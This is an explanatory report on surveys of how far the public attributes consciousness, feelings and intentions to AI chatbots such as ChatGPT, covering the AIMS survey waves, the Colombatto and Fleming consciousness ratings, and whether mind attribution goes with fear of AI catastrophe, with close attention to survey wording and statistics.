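# Surveys of how far the public attributes minds and intentions to AI chatbots, and whether attribution goes with fear of AI catastrophe

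## What the surveys measure and the words they use

Since 2021, researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction have surveyed the public about whether AI systems have minds. They ask whether chatbots such as ChatGPT are conscious, have feelings, understand their users, or want anything for themselves. These chatbots are built on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text. The subject drew worldwide attention in mid-2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine argued that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and needed legal protection. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. By then, the Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, had run the first wave of its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of US adults, as Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues report in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025).

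*Attribution* means a person's rating or statement that an AI system has some mental capacity, whether or not it does. Psychologists call the general habit of attributing minds *mind perception*, and people do it with dogs and babies as much as with machines. None of this research settles whether any AI system has a mind. *AI models as consciousness attributors* separates the question of whether a system is conscious from the question of whether people think it is. The answers can differ because the cues that sway people, such as a chatbot writing about its doubts or moods, may have nothing to do with what makes something conscious.

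### Four things "mind" can mean

Somebody who says that ChatGPT has a mind could mean several quite different things.

*Phenomenal consciousness* is subjective experience. There is something it feels like to smell coffee, but most people assume there is nothing it feels like to be a coffee machine, even though the machine has a heat sensor. Philosophers don't have a much better definition than this. *Should animal welfare be defined in terms of consciousness* (2022) acknowledges the problem and relies on examples instead.

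*Sentience* is the capacity for experiences that are good or bad for the one who has them, such as the pain of a stubbed toe or the pleasure of a warm bath. *Animal sentience* notes that some writers use the word for any subjective experience, but Anthis and colleagues gave their respondents the narrower meaning, with happiness and suffering as the examples.

*Understanding* is grasping what somebody means or feels. A friend hears you say "I'm fine" in a flat voice and puts the kettle on.

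To act with *intention* is to act because of something one wants. For example, a man walks to the fridge because he wants milk and believes there is some inside. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) defines an agent in the same terms, as something whose belief-like and desire-like states explain its actions.

Feelings and intentions don't always go together. A newborn feels pain but makes no plans, and many people would say that a chess program is trying to win without supposing that it minds losing. So the wording of a survey question matters a good deal. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) uses "subjective experience" as an umbrella term for both consciousness and sentience. A percentage from that survey doesn't measure the same thing as one from AIMS.

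Defining terms in a survey helps only partly, because respondents bring their own definitions. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), Pauketat, Shank and colleagues had 100 US adults rank the capacities that go with sentience. Respondents treated pain, pleasure and moods as the core, but their idea of sentience also included free will, self-awareness and human-like intelligence. People who say an AI is sentient may therefore also mean that it has some of these other capacities.

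It is also unclear how literally to take an answer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Theriault and Young (2014) point out that people can speak of a car as having "its own agenda" while knowing that it has no brain. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review of earlier studies which found that people do the same with artificial agents, ascribing goals to systems that they admit have none. A rating of 40 out of 100 for "deciding its own goals" could therefore reflect a belief, a convenient way of talking, or doubt.

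### Experience and agency

Most of the chatbot surveys take their structure from a one-page article, *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), published fifteen years before chatbots of this kind appeared. The researchers wanted to know whether people think minds differ in degree or in kind. Visitors to their website each picked one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans. They then compared 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a "sociable" robot named Kismet, judging which character in each of the 78 possible pairs had more of that capacity. The researchers analysed 2,399 completed surveys.

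They then averaged the judgments for each character and ran a factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying scores that can reproduce the pattern in many. Two scores accounted for 97% of the variation. The researchers named the first *experience*, which covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven other capacities, and the second *agency*, which covered self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. Respondents rated God high in agency and low in experience. They gave Kismet a moderate amount of agency and very little experience, and people have rated machines in roughly the same way since.

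Respondents thought characters rated higher in agency would be more deserving of punishment for causing a death, and said they would find it more painful to harm characters rated higher in experience. Gray and colleagues tied this to an old distinction between moral agents, who can do wrong, and moral patients, who can be wronged.

In Gray and colleagues' survey, experience accounted for 88% of the variation and agency for 8%, so a single scale from "no mind" to "full mind" would have captured most of it. Consciousness, worded as "having experiences and being aware of things", correlated almost equally with the two dimensions (0.71 and 0.69). When a survey has only one question about consciousness, some respondents may well be answering about feeling and others about thinking.

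The sample was also far from representative. Visitors came through links on psychology websites, 64% were women, and their average age was 30. More importantly, the analysis shows how *characters* differ in the average visitor's eyes, whereas a chatbot survey is about how people differ when they all judge the same thing. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) analysed differences between people in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. They had 410 US adults rate ChatGPT alone on 20 mental states and found much the same two groups of mental states.

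Other psychologists divide the mind into three parts instead of Gray's two dimensions, agency and experience. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) lists two such schemes, one of which uses body, heart and mind, but adopts Gray's dimensions. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) reduced Gray's scheme to four questions, two on each dimension, and found that 975 US adults rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault when generative AI does harm, also uses agency and experience.

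### How "agency" became two things

"Agency" is an awkward word for chatbots because it can mean both being clever and acting on one's own account. A satnav can plan a route, for example, but hardly anyone thinks it wants to reach the destination.

Colombatto and colleagues relabelled the dimension *intelligence* and measured it with capacities such as reasoning, memory, planning and knowing. Their list includes nothing about motives or power. In a 2023 supplement to AIMS, Anthis and colleagues asked whether LLMs have their own motivations, decide their own goals and seek power. They added these questions because of the growing interest in AI safety. Pauketat and colleagues measured much the same thing and called it autonomy. The plainest name for this second group of capacities is *self-direction*.

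| Study | Feeling | Thinking | Acting on its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | experience | agency | agency |
| Ladak and colleagues | experience | agency | agency |
| Colombatto and colleagues | experience | intelligence | no separate measure |
| Anthis and colleagues | emotions, feelings | analytical thinking, rationality | own goals, own motivations, seeking power |
| Pauketat and colleagues | sentience | cognitive items in a general mind scale | autonomy |

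### Why people see minds in machines at all

*Anthropomorphism* is the tendency to credit nonhuman things with human characteristics, motives or emotions. In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed that three conditions make people more likely to do this.

One reason people attribute minds to things is that knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to fit the thing. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* describes how small touches, such as a pair of eyes or a voice, can be enough. A chatbot's conversation is a stronger cue. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* cites research in which infants took the ability to converse as a sign of an agent. In one of these experiments, the conversation partner was a box covered in brown fur that answered an adult in beeps.

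Another condition is wanting to explain and predict what the thing will do. People are more likely to see a temperament in a car that sometimes fails to start than in one that always starts. The remaining condition is a lack of human company. Lonely people have more reason to see a machine as a companion, and companion apps such as Replika are built to offer friendship or romance.

People can treat a machine socially without believing that it has a mind. In a 1994 experiment at Stanford University, a computer taught students some facts, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Students who evaluated the computer on that same machine gave it an average score of 5.6, while those who evaluated it on an identical machine in the next room gave it 4.5. Clifford Nass and his team interpreted the higher scores as politeness, an automatic habit that doesn't require believing the machine has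 feelings. This interpretation became the "computers are social actors" theory.

The effect may not hold for every machine. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people, compared with 20 in the original, and both groups gave an average of 5.7. Heyselaar suspects that the effect occurs with new technology and wears off, though she allows that people today may assume that two computers share their data, and so have been polite on both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* offers the reasonable expectation that chatbots still trigger the effect, because they are new and much richer in social cues than a desktop computer. Either way, typing "please" to ChatGPT does not show that a person attributes anything to it, so the surveys have to ask about attribution directly.

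### Reading the numbers

A *nationally representative sample* is a group of respondents whose make-up mirrors the country's. For AIMS, Anthis and colleagues recruited people from commercial survey panels to match US census figures for age, gender, race, income and education. They then weighted the answers so that people in groups that were still underrepresented counted slightly more. They aimed for 1,100 people per wave, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points (for a share near one half, the margin is roughly 1/√n, and 1/√1,100 is 0.03). That margin covers only chance variation in who was sampled. People who join online panels may also use chatbots more than other people do, and matching the sample to census figures cannot correct for that. Some samples that researchers call representative match the population on fewer traits. Colombatto and colleagues, for example,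 matched theirs only on age and gender.

A *correlation coefficient*, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of answers move together. Each person's answer to a question can be expressed as a distance above or below the average, in units of the typical spread of answers. Multiplying each person's distances on the two questions and averaging the products gives *r*. It ranges from −1 (people high on one question are low on the other, in strict proportion) through 0 to 1. Its square is the share of variation that the two sets have in common, so an *r* of 0.20, which Colombatto and colleagues describe as weak to moderate, corresponds to 4%. Gray and colleagues found an *r* of 0.82 between agency and deserving punishment, but they correlated averages for 13 characters, and averaging removes differences between individuals. Surveys that compare individuals rarely find correlations that high.

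A *regression coefficient*, often written *B*, is the average change in one answer for each one-step change in another, with the other factors in the calculation held constant. Those factors can include only what the researchers measured. Suppose researchers predict attribution on a 100-point scale from chatbot use and age, and *B* for use is 3. Then among people of the same age, each step up the scale of use goes with an average of three more points of attribution. The size of *B* depends on the scales, so a *B* of 3 in one survey and 0.3 in another may describe equally strong links.

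### The two questions

A recurring question in this research is whether people who use chatbots more also attribute more mind to them. If they do, use might raise attribution, because hours of fluent conversation reduce a person's doubts. Attribution might also raise use, because a chatbot that seems to understand you is better company. Or something else might raise both, such as loneliness, given the account of anthropomorphism above, or a general readiness to see minds everywhere (Pauketat and colleagues measured this with a scale that includes an item on how far a tree has a mind of its own). A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. An experiment that randomly assigns people to talk with a chatbot can test whether use raises attribution, at least over the length of the experiment.

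"Use" can also refer to different kinds of product. Colombatto and colleagues asked separately about chatbots like ChatGPT, social apps like Replika and voice assistants like Siri. An hour with each may affect a person's beliefs differently.

The other question is whether people who attribute more mind to AI also worry more about catastrophe, meaning that AI causes human extinction or escapes human control. They might worry more because a system with its own goals can turn on us, which is easier to imagine for someone who already thinks that ChatGPT has motives and seeks power. But they might equally worry less, because a system with feelings seems friendly and could care about people, or at least be open to appeals. Gray's moral findings fit this distinction between goals and feelings, since agency went with blame and experience with a reluctance to harm.

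The link between attributing feelings to chatbots and fearing them less is shakier. People expect machines to compute and plan but not to feel, and according to *Uncanny Valley in Conversation*, this makes apparent feelings more jarring than apparent planning. A chatbot's apparent suffering might itself frighten people. There may also be no link between attributing a mind to AI and fearing catastrophe. A person can fear an AI system that has no inner life but pursues a badly chosen target, and can also think a chatbot is conscious but harmless.

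Surveys also differ in how they measure fear. *Perceived threat* is agreement that AI may harm oneself, one's country or future generations, which could include worry about losing a job. *Catastrophic risk concern* is narrower, as in the AIMS statement that AI is likely to cause human extinction. A link between mind attribution and perceived threat is therefore weak evidence of a link between mind attribution and catastrophic risk concern. The measure of mind attribution matters just as much. If attributing goals to AI raises fear and attributing feelings lowers it, a survey that averages the two into one "mind" score could find no correlation.

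## The AIMS survey of US adults, 2021 to 2026

AIMS began a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it can show whether the public's beliefs about AI minds changed as chatbots spread. Its researchers put the same 86 questions to 1,232 US adults in late 2021, 1,169 in spring 2023, 1,099 in late 2024, 1,151 in November 2025 and 1,344 in November 2026, according to the Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), the press release for the latest wave. They recruited new people each time.

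*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports that respondents in the first wave read a broad definition of "robots/AIs" as well as the definition of sentience, with its examples of happiness and suffering. "Robots/AIs" included robots, virtual copies of human brains and computer programs that solve problems, whether they exist now or only in the future. AIMS is therefore not specifically a survey about chatbots. Respondents who said in 2021 that an existing AI was sentient can't have been thinking of ChatGPT, and may have had a companion robot or a voice assistant in mind.

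The order of the questions may also matter. Respondents answered about fifty other questions before being asked whether any existing AI is sentient, and many of those were about things like torturing sentient robots or making them work without their consent. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that the survey probably implied that sentient AI was possible, and that some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. Either could raise the numbers, but the effect should be about the same in every wave, so AIMS is better at detecting change than at measuring the true level of belief.

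### Belief that AI is already sentient

In 2021, 18% of respondents said that some existing AI is sentient. Anthis and colleagues reported 18.8% in 2023, and the share was 17% in 2026. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The margin of error on the change from 2021 to 2026 is about three percentage points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of four points to a rise of two.

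Chatbot use grew sharply over the same years. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% of US adults in May 2026 had used an LLM in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. If using chatbots led many people to believe that AI is sentient, the share who believe it should have risen by now. Chatbot use could still have a small effect, or a larger one offset by something else, such as people learning more about how chatbots work.

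In 2023, 39% of respondents said they were not sure whether any existing AI is sentient, about twice as many as said yes. In 2026, almost 70% agreed that most people who are important to them think AI cannot have feelings, according to Gault (2026), *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*, an article for the news site 404 Media.

Respondents also rated current AIs from 0 to 100 on four capacities: thinking analytically, being rational, experiencing emotions and having feelings. Average ratings rose from 2021 to 2023, but the rise is more certain for thinking than for feeling. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, compared 93 results across the two waves. Because four or five of these would look significant by chance alone, they applied a stricter test. Nine changes passed, including the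 rise in the average of the four mind ratings, which the researchers attributed to higher ratings for analytical thinking.

The Sentience Institute reports that by 2026, views of AI as having emotions and feelings had fallen back to 2021 levels. Respondents also felt less socially connected to AI than before. Perhaps chatbots seemed most alive when they were new, which would fit Heyselaar's suspicion that people respond socially to a technology until they get used to it. Or the 2023 ratings for feeling may have been a little high by chance, making the later decline look larger than it was.

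The average of the four ratings, 45.6 in the 2024 wave, is hard to interpret because different patterns of ratings can produce it. A person could rate AI about 46 on every item, or 80 on the two thinking items and 11 on the two feeling items. The second pattern is more likely, given how people rated Kismet the robot in Gray's survey. The average can also rise because people become more impressed with AI's reasoning, even if none of them thinks it feels anything.

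The main survey covers goals and motives much less. In the closest question, respondents rated from 0 to 10 the extent to which "the average AI" has intentions. Pauketat and colleagues added this rating to the answers to three other questions, on whether the average robot has consciousness, the average computer has a mind of its own and the average digital simulation has emotions. They used the total to measure how prone each person is to anthropomorphise. This tendency predicted moral concern for AI, but less strongly and less consistently than the belief that artificial beings contain a spirit did.

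The total of these answers mixes intentions with feelings, which makes it less useful for studying fear. The supplementary AIMS survey of 2023 asked about goals and power-seeking separately.

### Worry about harm

Respondents also said whether they agreed that robots and AIs "may be harmful" to them personally, to people in the USA and to future generations. Anthis and colleagues report that agreement about future generations rose from 69.2% in 2021 to 74.7% in 2023. It was about 82% in 2026.

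That last figure comes from Gault, who describes it as the share of people who believe that sentient machines will harm humans. Gault's 2021 figure of 69% matches the survey statement about future generations, but that statement is about robots and AIs in general, and about harm that may happen rather than harm that will. Gault's wording implies that people fear AI because it is sentient, though someone who thinks of AI as a dangerous, mindless tool could agree with the statement just as readily.

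The worry figures also cover only people who gave an opinion, whereas the sentience figures cover everyone, including those who weren't sure. In 2021, an average of 11% chose "No opinion" on the harm statements. If that share applies to the statement about future generations, the 69% of people with an opinion who agreed with it are about 62% of all respondents. Excluding people who weren't sure about sentience in 2023 raises belief in sentience from 19% to 31%. With either adjustment, the gap between worry and belief in sentience is still wide, but narrower than in the published figures.

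Undecided people making up their minds can't explain all of the rise in worry, because the share of all respondents who disagreed that AI may harm future generations also fell. It was about 27% in 2021 and at most 18% in 2026, however many people had no opinion that year.

Worry therefore rose by about 13 points while belief in AI sentience did not change, so growth in that belief can't have caused the increase. Even if the link were strong, with people who think AI is sentient 20 points more likely to worry than other people, another 65% of all adults would have had to adopt the belief to raise worry across the population by 13 points.

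There are other possible causes. Jacy Reese Anthis, one of the survey's researchers, told Gault that AI had stopped being science fiction for people, and mentioned low-quality AI content, data centres and job losses. None of these depends on people thinking that AI has a mind. The harm statements also measure perceived threat in general, which includes job losses as well as extinction.

Beliefs about AI minds may still contribute to these fears. The sentience question is about AIs that exist today, whereas the harm statements cover AIs that don't exist yet, so someone who believes that ChatGPT feels nothing may still fear later AIs that they expect to have minds. Pauketat and colleagues found that respondents in 2023 thought AI sentience within 100 years more likely than respondents in 2021 had. The median guess for its arrival also shortened from ten years to five, although that change was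 not statistically significant.

The 2026 press release does not report a trend for intentions either. People may have come to see AI as more determined to pursue its own goals without seeing it as more sentient, and the sentience series would not show that change.

### Why trends can't show who is worried

In 2026, 17% of respondents thought that some AI is sentient, and 82% worried about what AI will do to future generations. Anywhere from none to all of the 17% could be among the worried. None is possible because the other 83% of respondents are enough to make up the 82%.

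Adding earlier years doesn't show whether people who believe AI is sentient are more worried than others. If worry grew equally in both groups, the national figures would show rising worry and flat attribution whether believers had been more worried or calmer all along. Because each wave has new respondents, the survey also can't show whether many people gave up the belief while others took it up.

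Moral concern for AIs fell between 2021 and 2026. Agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect dropped from 75% to 64%, and support for welfare standards to protect them dropped from 59% to 51%. Janet Pauketat, who leads the survey, said in the Sentience Institute release that growing worry could have "drastic consequences" for how people treat advanced AIs. The rise in worry and fall in moral concern might suggest that fear made people care less about AIs.

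The 2021 answers don't support this very well. Pauketat and colleagues measured caution as support for bans on developing sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. More cautious people tended to see AI as more threatening, but their caution was unrelated to how much moral consideration they gave sentient AIs. They did expect AI welfare to matter less as a social issue in the future, so there may be some link, but it is much weaker than the trend lines suggest.

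AIMS respondents answer questions about both AI's mind and its dangers, so a researcher with the individual responses can check whether the two sets of answers are correlated within a wave. This is different from comparing percentages between years.

### The same questions on another panel

In late 2024, the AIMS researchers gave the survey to their usual census-matched sample, recruited through the polling company Ipsos and other panels. They also gave it to 1,510 US adults from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Many experiments on AI minds use Prolific because it is quick. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that the two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions, even though the researchers had used Prolific's "Representative Sample" option.

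| Late 2024 | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Some existing AI is sentient | 17% | 11% |
| No existing AI is sentient | 45% | 64% |
| Not sure | 38% | 25% |
| Sentient AI is possible | 35% | 41% |
| Average mind rating (0–100) | 45.6 | 40.6 |
| Average perceived threat (1–7) | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |

The biggest difference on the belief questions is that far more people on Prolific were sure that no AI is sentient, though slightly more also thought that AI could be sentient one day. A survey run only on Prolific would make the public look more certain than it is.

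Prolific respondents were also more liberal, less religious and better educated. Fewer than 1% of them had left school without a diploma, compared with 10% of the Ipsos sample. The researchers checked whether adjusting the Prolific answers to match the country's make-up would correct for these differences. For each trait on which the samples differ, they estimated how strongly it goes with the answer and how much of the gap between the samples' answers it explains.

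For the mind ratings, the adjustment widened the gap between the two samples. Prolific respondents rated AI 5 points lower than Ipsos respondents did. Based on the traits in the calculation, they should have rated it about 2 points higher, partly because they had more exposure to AI and exposure went with higher ratings. That leaves a difference of about 7 points unexplained.

People on the Ipsos panels may be more inclined to agree with survey statements in general. Their averages were higher for perceived threat, but also for moral concern, support for bans and willingness to campaign for sentient AI, which don't naturally go together. But they were less likely to say that sentient AI is possible, which counts against this explanation. If a general tendency to agree is part of the explanation, then 17% is somewhat too high as an estimate of how many Americans believe in AI sentience, and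 matching the sample to the census would not correct it.

An experiment on Prolific that randomly assigns people to two conditions can still detect a difference between the conditions, even when the sample is unusual. However, the percentages it finds don't carry over to the country as a whole.

### Whether people who use AI more fear it more

The 2026 press release shows that worry about AI rose over five years in which AI use also rose. It doesn't show what Gault's article claims in its opening, that people's dislike of AI and their worries about what lies ahead grow as they have more contact with it. Many other things changed over those years, and worry may have grown most among people who never use a chatbot.

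Other polls have found the same national pattern. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it grew more negative. Gallup found that familiarity with AI and negative opinions of it had both grown in every age group by 2026. The change was sharpest among adults under 30, of whom 47% said that AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. The poll compares one year with another, so it doesn't show that heavy users turned against AI. Even among adults under 30, the heaviest users could be the most content.

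Testing the claim requires comparing people within a single survey. AIMS allows this only roughly, because its measure of exposure to AI averages two questions: how often respondents interact with AI or robotic devices that respond to them and choose their own behaviour, and how often they read or watch anything about AI, from science fiction to research papers. Someone who often reads novels about robots but never uses a chatbot can therefore score as high as someone who uses one every day.

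In 2021, Pauketat and colleagues found that people with more exposure to stories and information about AI scored higher on five of the six measures that AIMS groups as moral consideration, which include the mind ratings. Owning an AI or robotic device made no significant difference to any of the six. The researchers concluded that such exposure may shape opinion more than ownership. However, the survey predates ChatGPT, and owning a device such as a robot vacuum cleaner gives people little reason to wonder whether it has a mind.

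In the 2024 data, each step up the exposure scale went with roughly three more points of attributed mind out of 100. This estimate is derived from the figures that Pauketat and colleagues published for the gap between the two panels. People with more exposure also saw AI as slightly less threatening, but people who had ticked more items on a separate checklist of experiences saw it as more threatening. The checklist included talking to an AI, but also reading a book about AI ethics, discussing AI with friends or family, and seeing someone abuse a robot. People who are already worried about AI probably read about it and discuss it more.

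AIMS offers some evidence that exposure to AI goes with attributing more mind to it, but no clear evidence that exposure goes with more fear. Neither measure isolates chatbot use, so the survey can't show whether chatbots are related to mind attribution or fear.

When the researchers compared individuals, those with more exposure to AI attributed more mind to it. The panel averages show the opposite pattern, with Prolific respondents having much more experience with AI than Ipsos respondents but attributing less mind to it. Comparing the panels gets the direction wrong because they also differ in ways that nobody measured.

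### What people compare AI to

The AIMS series suggests that the public sees no more mind in AI than it did before ChatGPT. A study of metaphors, *From tools to thieves* (2025), seems to contradict this. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans a month on Prolific to complete the sentence "AI is like..." and collected 11,790 usable answers over 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. People compared AI to calculators, brains, search engines, dogs, genies and God.

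To measure how human-like each metaphor was, the researchers used a language model that fills in missing words. They blanked out the word for AI in the sentence and had the model estimate how likely "he", "she" and "it" were to fill the gap. The score is

log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

where P is the estimated probability of each word. The score is above zero when "he" or "she" is likelier than "it". "He is a teacher" is a much more ordinary sentence than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like. "AI is a library" does not.

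The share of human-like metaphors grew by 34% over the period. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while comparisons to computers and search engines became rarer. The metaphors also became 41% warmer on the researchers' scale, which runs from words associated with coldness to words associated with warmth. Perceived competence, measured in a similar way, fell by 8%.

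These scores are rough, so the 41% rise in warmth is much less precise than it sounds. The program rated "Shoddy thief" as warm, for example, and a comparison with a "forever friend" as cold. Such errors matter less for a trend across thousands of answers than for judging one person, and the shift from computers to assistants is visible without any scoring.

The metaphors were collected almost exactly between the 2023 and 2024 waves of AIMS, when the share of respondents who thought some AI was sentient went from 18.8% to 17%, so timing doesn't explain the contrast. But the samples are different, and people on Prolific had more experience with AI, so their views may have been changing differently.

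The better explanation is that the two studies ask about different things. Cheng and colleagues asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, and a metaphor can describe a job without implying that whoever does it has feelings. Someone who used ChatGPT to look things up in 2023 and to draft emails in 2024 might well switch from "search engine" to "assistant" without changing their mind about whether it is conscious. One respondent compared AI to a genius friend who "doesn't have a high emotional capacity". This counts as a human-like metaphor, though the respondent would presumably give AI a low score for having feelings. The public can become more used to treating AI as a kind of colleague while remaining just as doubtful that it is conscious.

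In the study, people who had heard of or used more AI tools trusted AI more and were more willing to use it in future. This exposure was the strongest predictor of both. The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that people come to dislike AI through contact with it, though trusting AI doesn't rule out fearing it. People may also use AI more because they already trust it, and the researchers are clear that their data can't show what causes what.

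People who used more human-like metaphors for AI tended to trust it slightly more, but the 57 people who compared it to a thief, a thoroughly human metaphor, trusted it less. Women and non-binary people also trusted AI less than men did, although they used more human-like metaphors. People of colour used more human-like metaphors than white people and trusted AI more.

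## The 2023 survey on whether ChatGPT is conscious

The widely reported figure that two-thirds of people think ChatGPT is conscious comes from a survey of 300 US residents in July 2023, eight months after OpenAI released the chatbot. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) used the survey to study whether the public attributes phenomenal consciousness to LLMs, giving feelings and sensations as examples. AIMS, another 2023 survey, found that fewer than one in five US adults thought any existing AI was sentient. Differences in how the two surveys asked the question and counted the answers probably explain much of the gap.

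### A scale from 1 to 100

Respondents read a short description of ChatGPT and rated its capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100. Colombatto and colleagues, who reused the measure a year later, report that 1 meant "clearly does not have conscious experiences" and 100 meant "clearly has conscious experiences". Respondents also rated ChatGPT on other mental states, such as planning, reasoning and feeling emotions, and reported how often they used it.

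The researchers recruited people online and roughly matched the sample to the US population on age and gender, according to *Tool or conscious entity?* (McKenzie, 2024), an interview with Colombatto in a University of Waterloo student newspaper. With 300 people, the margin of error on a figure near two-thirds is about five percentage points. Results on questions like these can also vary between online samples, as they did between the two AIMS samples.

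A third of respondents (33%) chose 1, the lowest point on the scale. The two-thirds reported in headlines are the 67% who chose any higher number. The mean rating was 25.56. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) gives the median as 16, so half of the respondents chose 16 or less.

### What "two-thirds" counts

Suppose five people answer 1, 1, 5, 10 and 90. Three of the five are above the lowest point, so 60% attribute some possibility of consciousness to ChatGPT. But the mean is 21.4, the median is 5, and only one person thinks ChatGPT is closer to "clearly conscious" than to "clearly not". Very different groups would produce the same 60%:

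| Five ratings | Above 1 | Mean | Median | Above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 60% | 1.6 | 2 | 0% |
| 1, 1, 5, 10, 90 | 60% | 21.4 | 5 | 20% |
| 1, 1, 60, 70, 80 | 60% | 42.4 | 60 | 60% |

The real sample was more like the middle row than the bottom one. If 33% of people chose 1 and the overall mean was 25.56, the remaining 67% must have averaged about 38:

(25.56 − 0.33 × 1) / 0.67 ≈ 38

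So even the people in the widely reported two-thirds were, on average, on the sceptical side of the scale. Because the median was 16, fewer than half of all respondents can have answered above 50. The mean and median are consistent with any share from zero to nearly half, but Colombatto told McKenzie that some respondents were willing to say ChatGPT is as conscious as a human, so the share was above zero. Colombatto and Fleming put their data online, so anyone can apply a different cut-off.

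Few people might say yes if asked whether ChatGPT is conscious, given its average rating of around 25. In the 2021 wave of AIMS, by Anthis and colleagues, respondents gave current AIs a higher average rating for having feelings, 33.7 out of 100, but only 18% said that any existing AI was sentient.

AIMS respondents could also say they were not sure, both about AI in general and, in the 2023 supplement, about ChatGPT. On a scale from 1 to 100, unsure people have to pick a number, and almost any number puts them among those who attribute some consciousness. In the main 2023 wave of AIMS, 58% of people either said yes or were not sure, which is not far from 67%. The comparison is rough, because AIMS asked about sentience and about any AI. Still, a large part of the 67% may be people who don't know whether ChatGPT is conscious.

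Careless answers inflate the figure too. Someone who picks a number at random has a 99% chance of choosing one above 1. Someone who means "no" but picks 3, because it seems close enough, also counts as attributing some consciousness. The only error likely to put many people wrongly at the bottom is choosing 1 out of impatience.

The same method of counting may exaggerate the gap between the public and experts. Colombatto and Fleming found their result somewhat surprising because experts consider LLMs highly unlikely to be conscious. But a neuroscientist who thinks there is a 5% chance that ChatGPT is conscious might well answer 5, and would then count among the two-thirds. Caviola reads the evidence on public opinion as showing widespread scepticism about AI sentience, a view that fits the mean and median better than the headlines do.

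*Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025), a smaller survey, has the same problem in a more extreme form. In it, 123 people rated how likely it is that AI could experience subjective consciousness, from 1 ("completely unlikely") to 5. Eleven chose 1. The researchers counted the other 112 (91%), including anyone who chose 2, as indicating that AI could be conscious in some way. The question was also about what AI *could* experience, so a person could give a high rating while thinking that today's chatbots feel nothing. And 94% of the respondents had a university degree, so they weren't typical of any country's population.

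### What a rating of 16 means

Someone who gives ChatGPT a 16 might think that it probably isn't conscious but that there is a small chance it is. Or they might be sure that it is conscious, but only faintly, perhaps like an insect.

Descriptions of the study are inconsistent about whether its scale measures confidence that ChatGPT is conscious or the degree to which it is conscious. Colombatto and Fleming write of "some possibility" of consciousness in their abstract and "varying degrees" of it in their conclusion. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* describes the scale as a measure of confidence. The word "clearly" in the scale's labels fits confidence best, but the labels can also be read as describing degree.

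Respondents can also give ChatGPT a high rating without believing it is conscious. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, lists ten attitudes that the statement "ChatGPT is conscious" could express, from deliberate pretence to delusion. Some respondents may give the answer they think the researchers expect, particularly since news stories often describe chatbots in psychological terms. Others may be showing loyalty to a group, such as an online community of Replika fans. Peters compares this to US conservatives who agreed in polls that Obama was the antichrist, apparently to show which side they were on, but who didn't then panic about it.

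Other attitudes on the list come closer to belief. A person may go along with the idea that a companion app cares about them, as they might with a cartoon character, because that makes the conversation more enjoyable. Another may treat chatbots as conscious just in case, without judging that they are. People can also half believe something, so that it affects their thinking only in some situations.

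A single rating can't separate these attitudes. According to Peters, real commitment to a claim depends on whether a person relies on it in reasoning and decisions, and on how firmly they hold it against contrary evidence. A survey could test this, for example, by asking people whether they would mind deleting a chatbot, or by explaining how LLMs work and then asking for a second rating.

Ratings can also miss people who attribute consciousness to chatbots. Peters gives the example of a user who sincerely denies that chatbots are conscious but feels guilty after insulting one. That user would choose 1 and be counted as a firm sceptic. But someone can feel guilty without believing that the chatbot is hurt, just as people can be polite to a computer without believing that it has feelings.

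### From the scale to the headlines

The University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, announced the results under the headline "Is AI conscious? Most people say yes". The text below the headline is more careful, saying that two-thirds of people think tools like ChatGPT have "some degree" of consciousness. But it also quotes Colombatto as saying that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality". A rating of 2 out of 100 is hardly a yes, and a median of 16 is hard to reconcile with Colombatto's statement.

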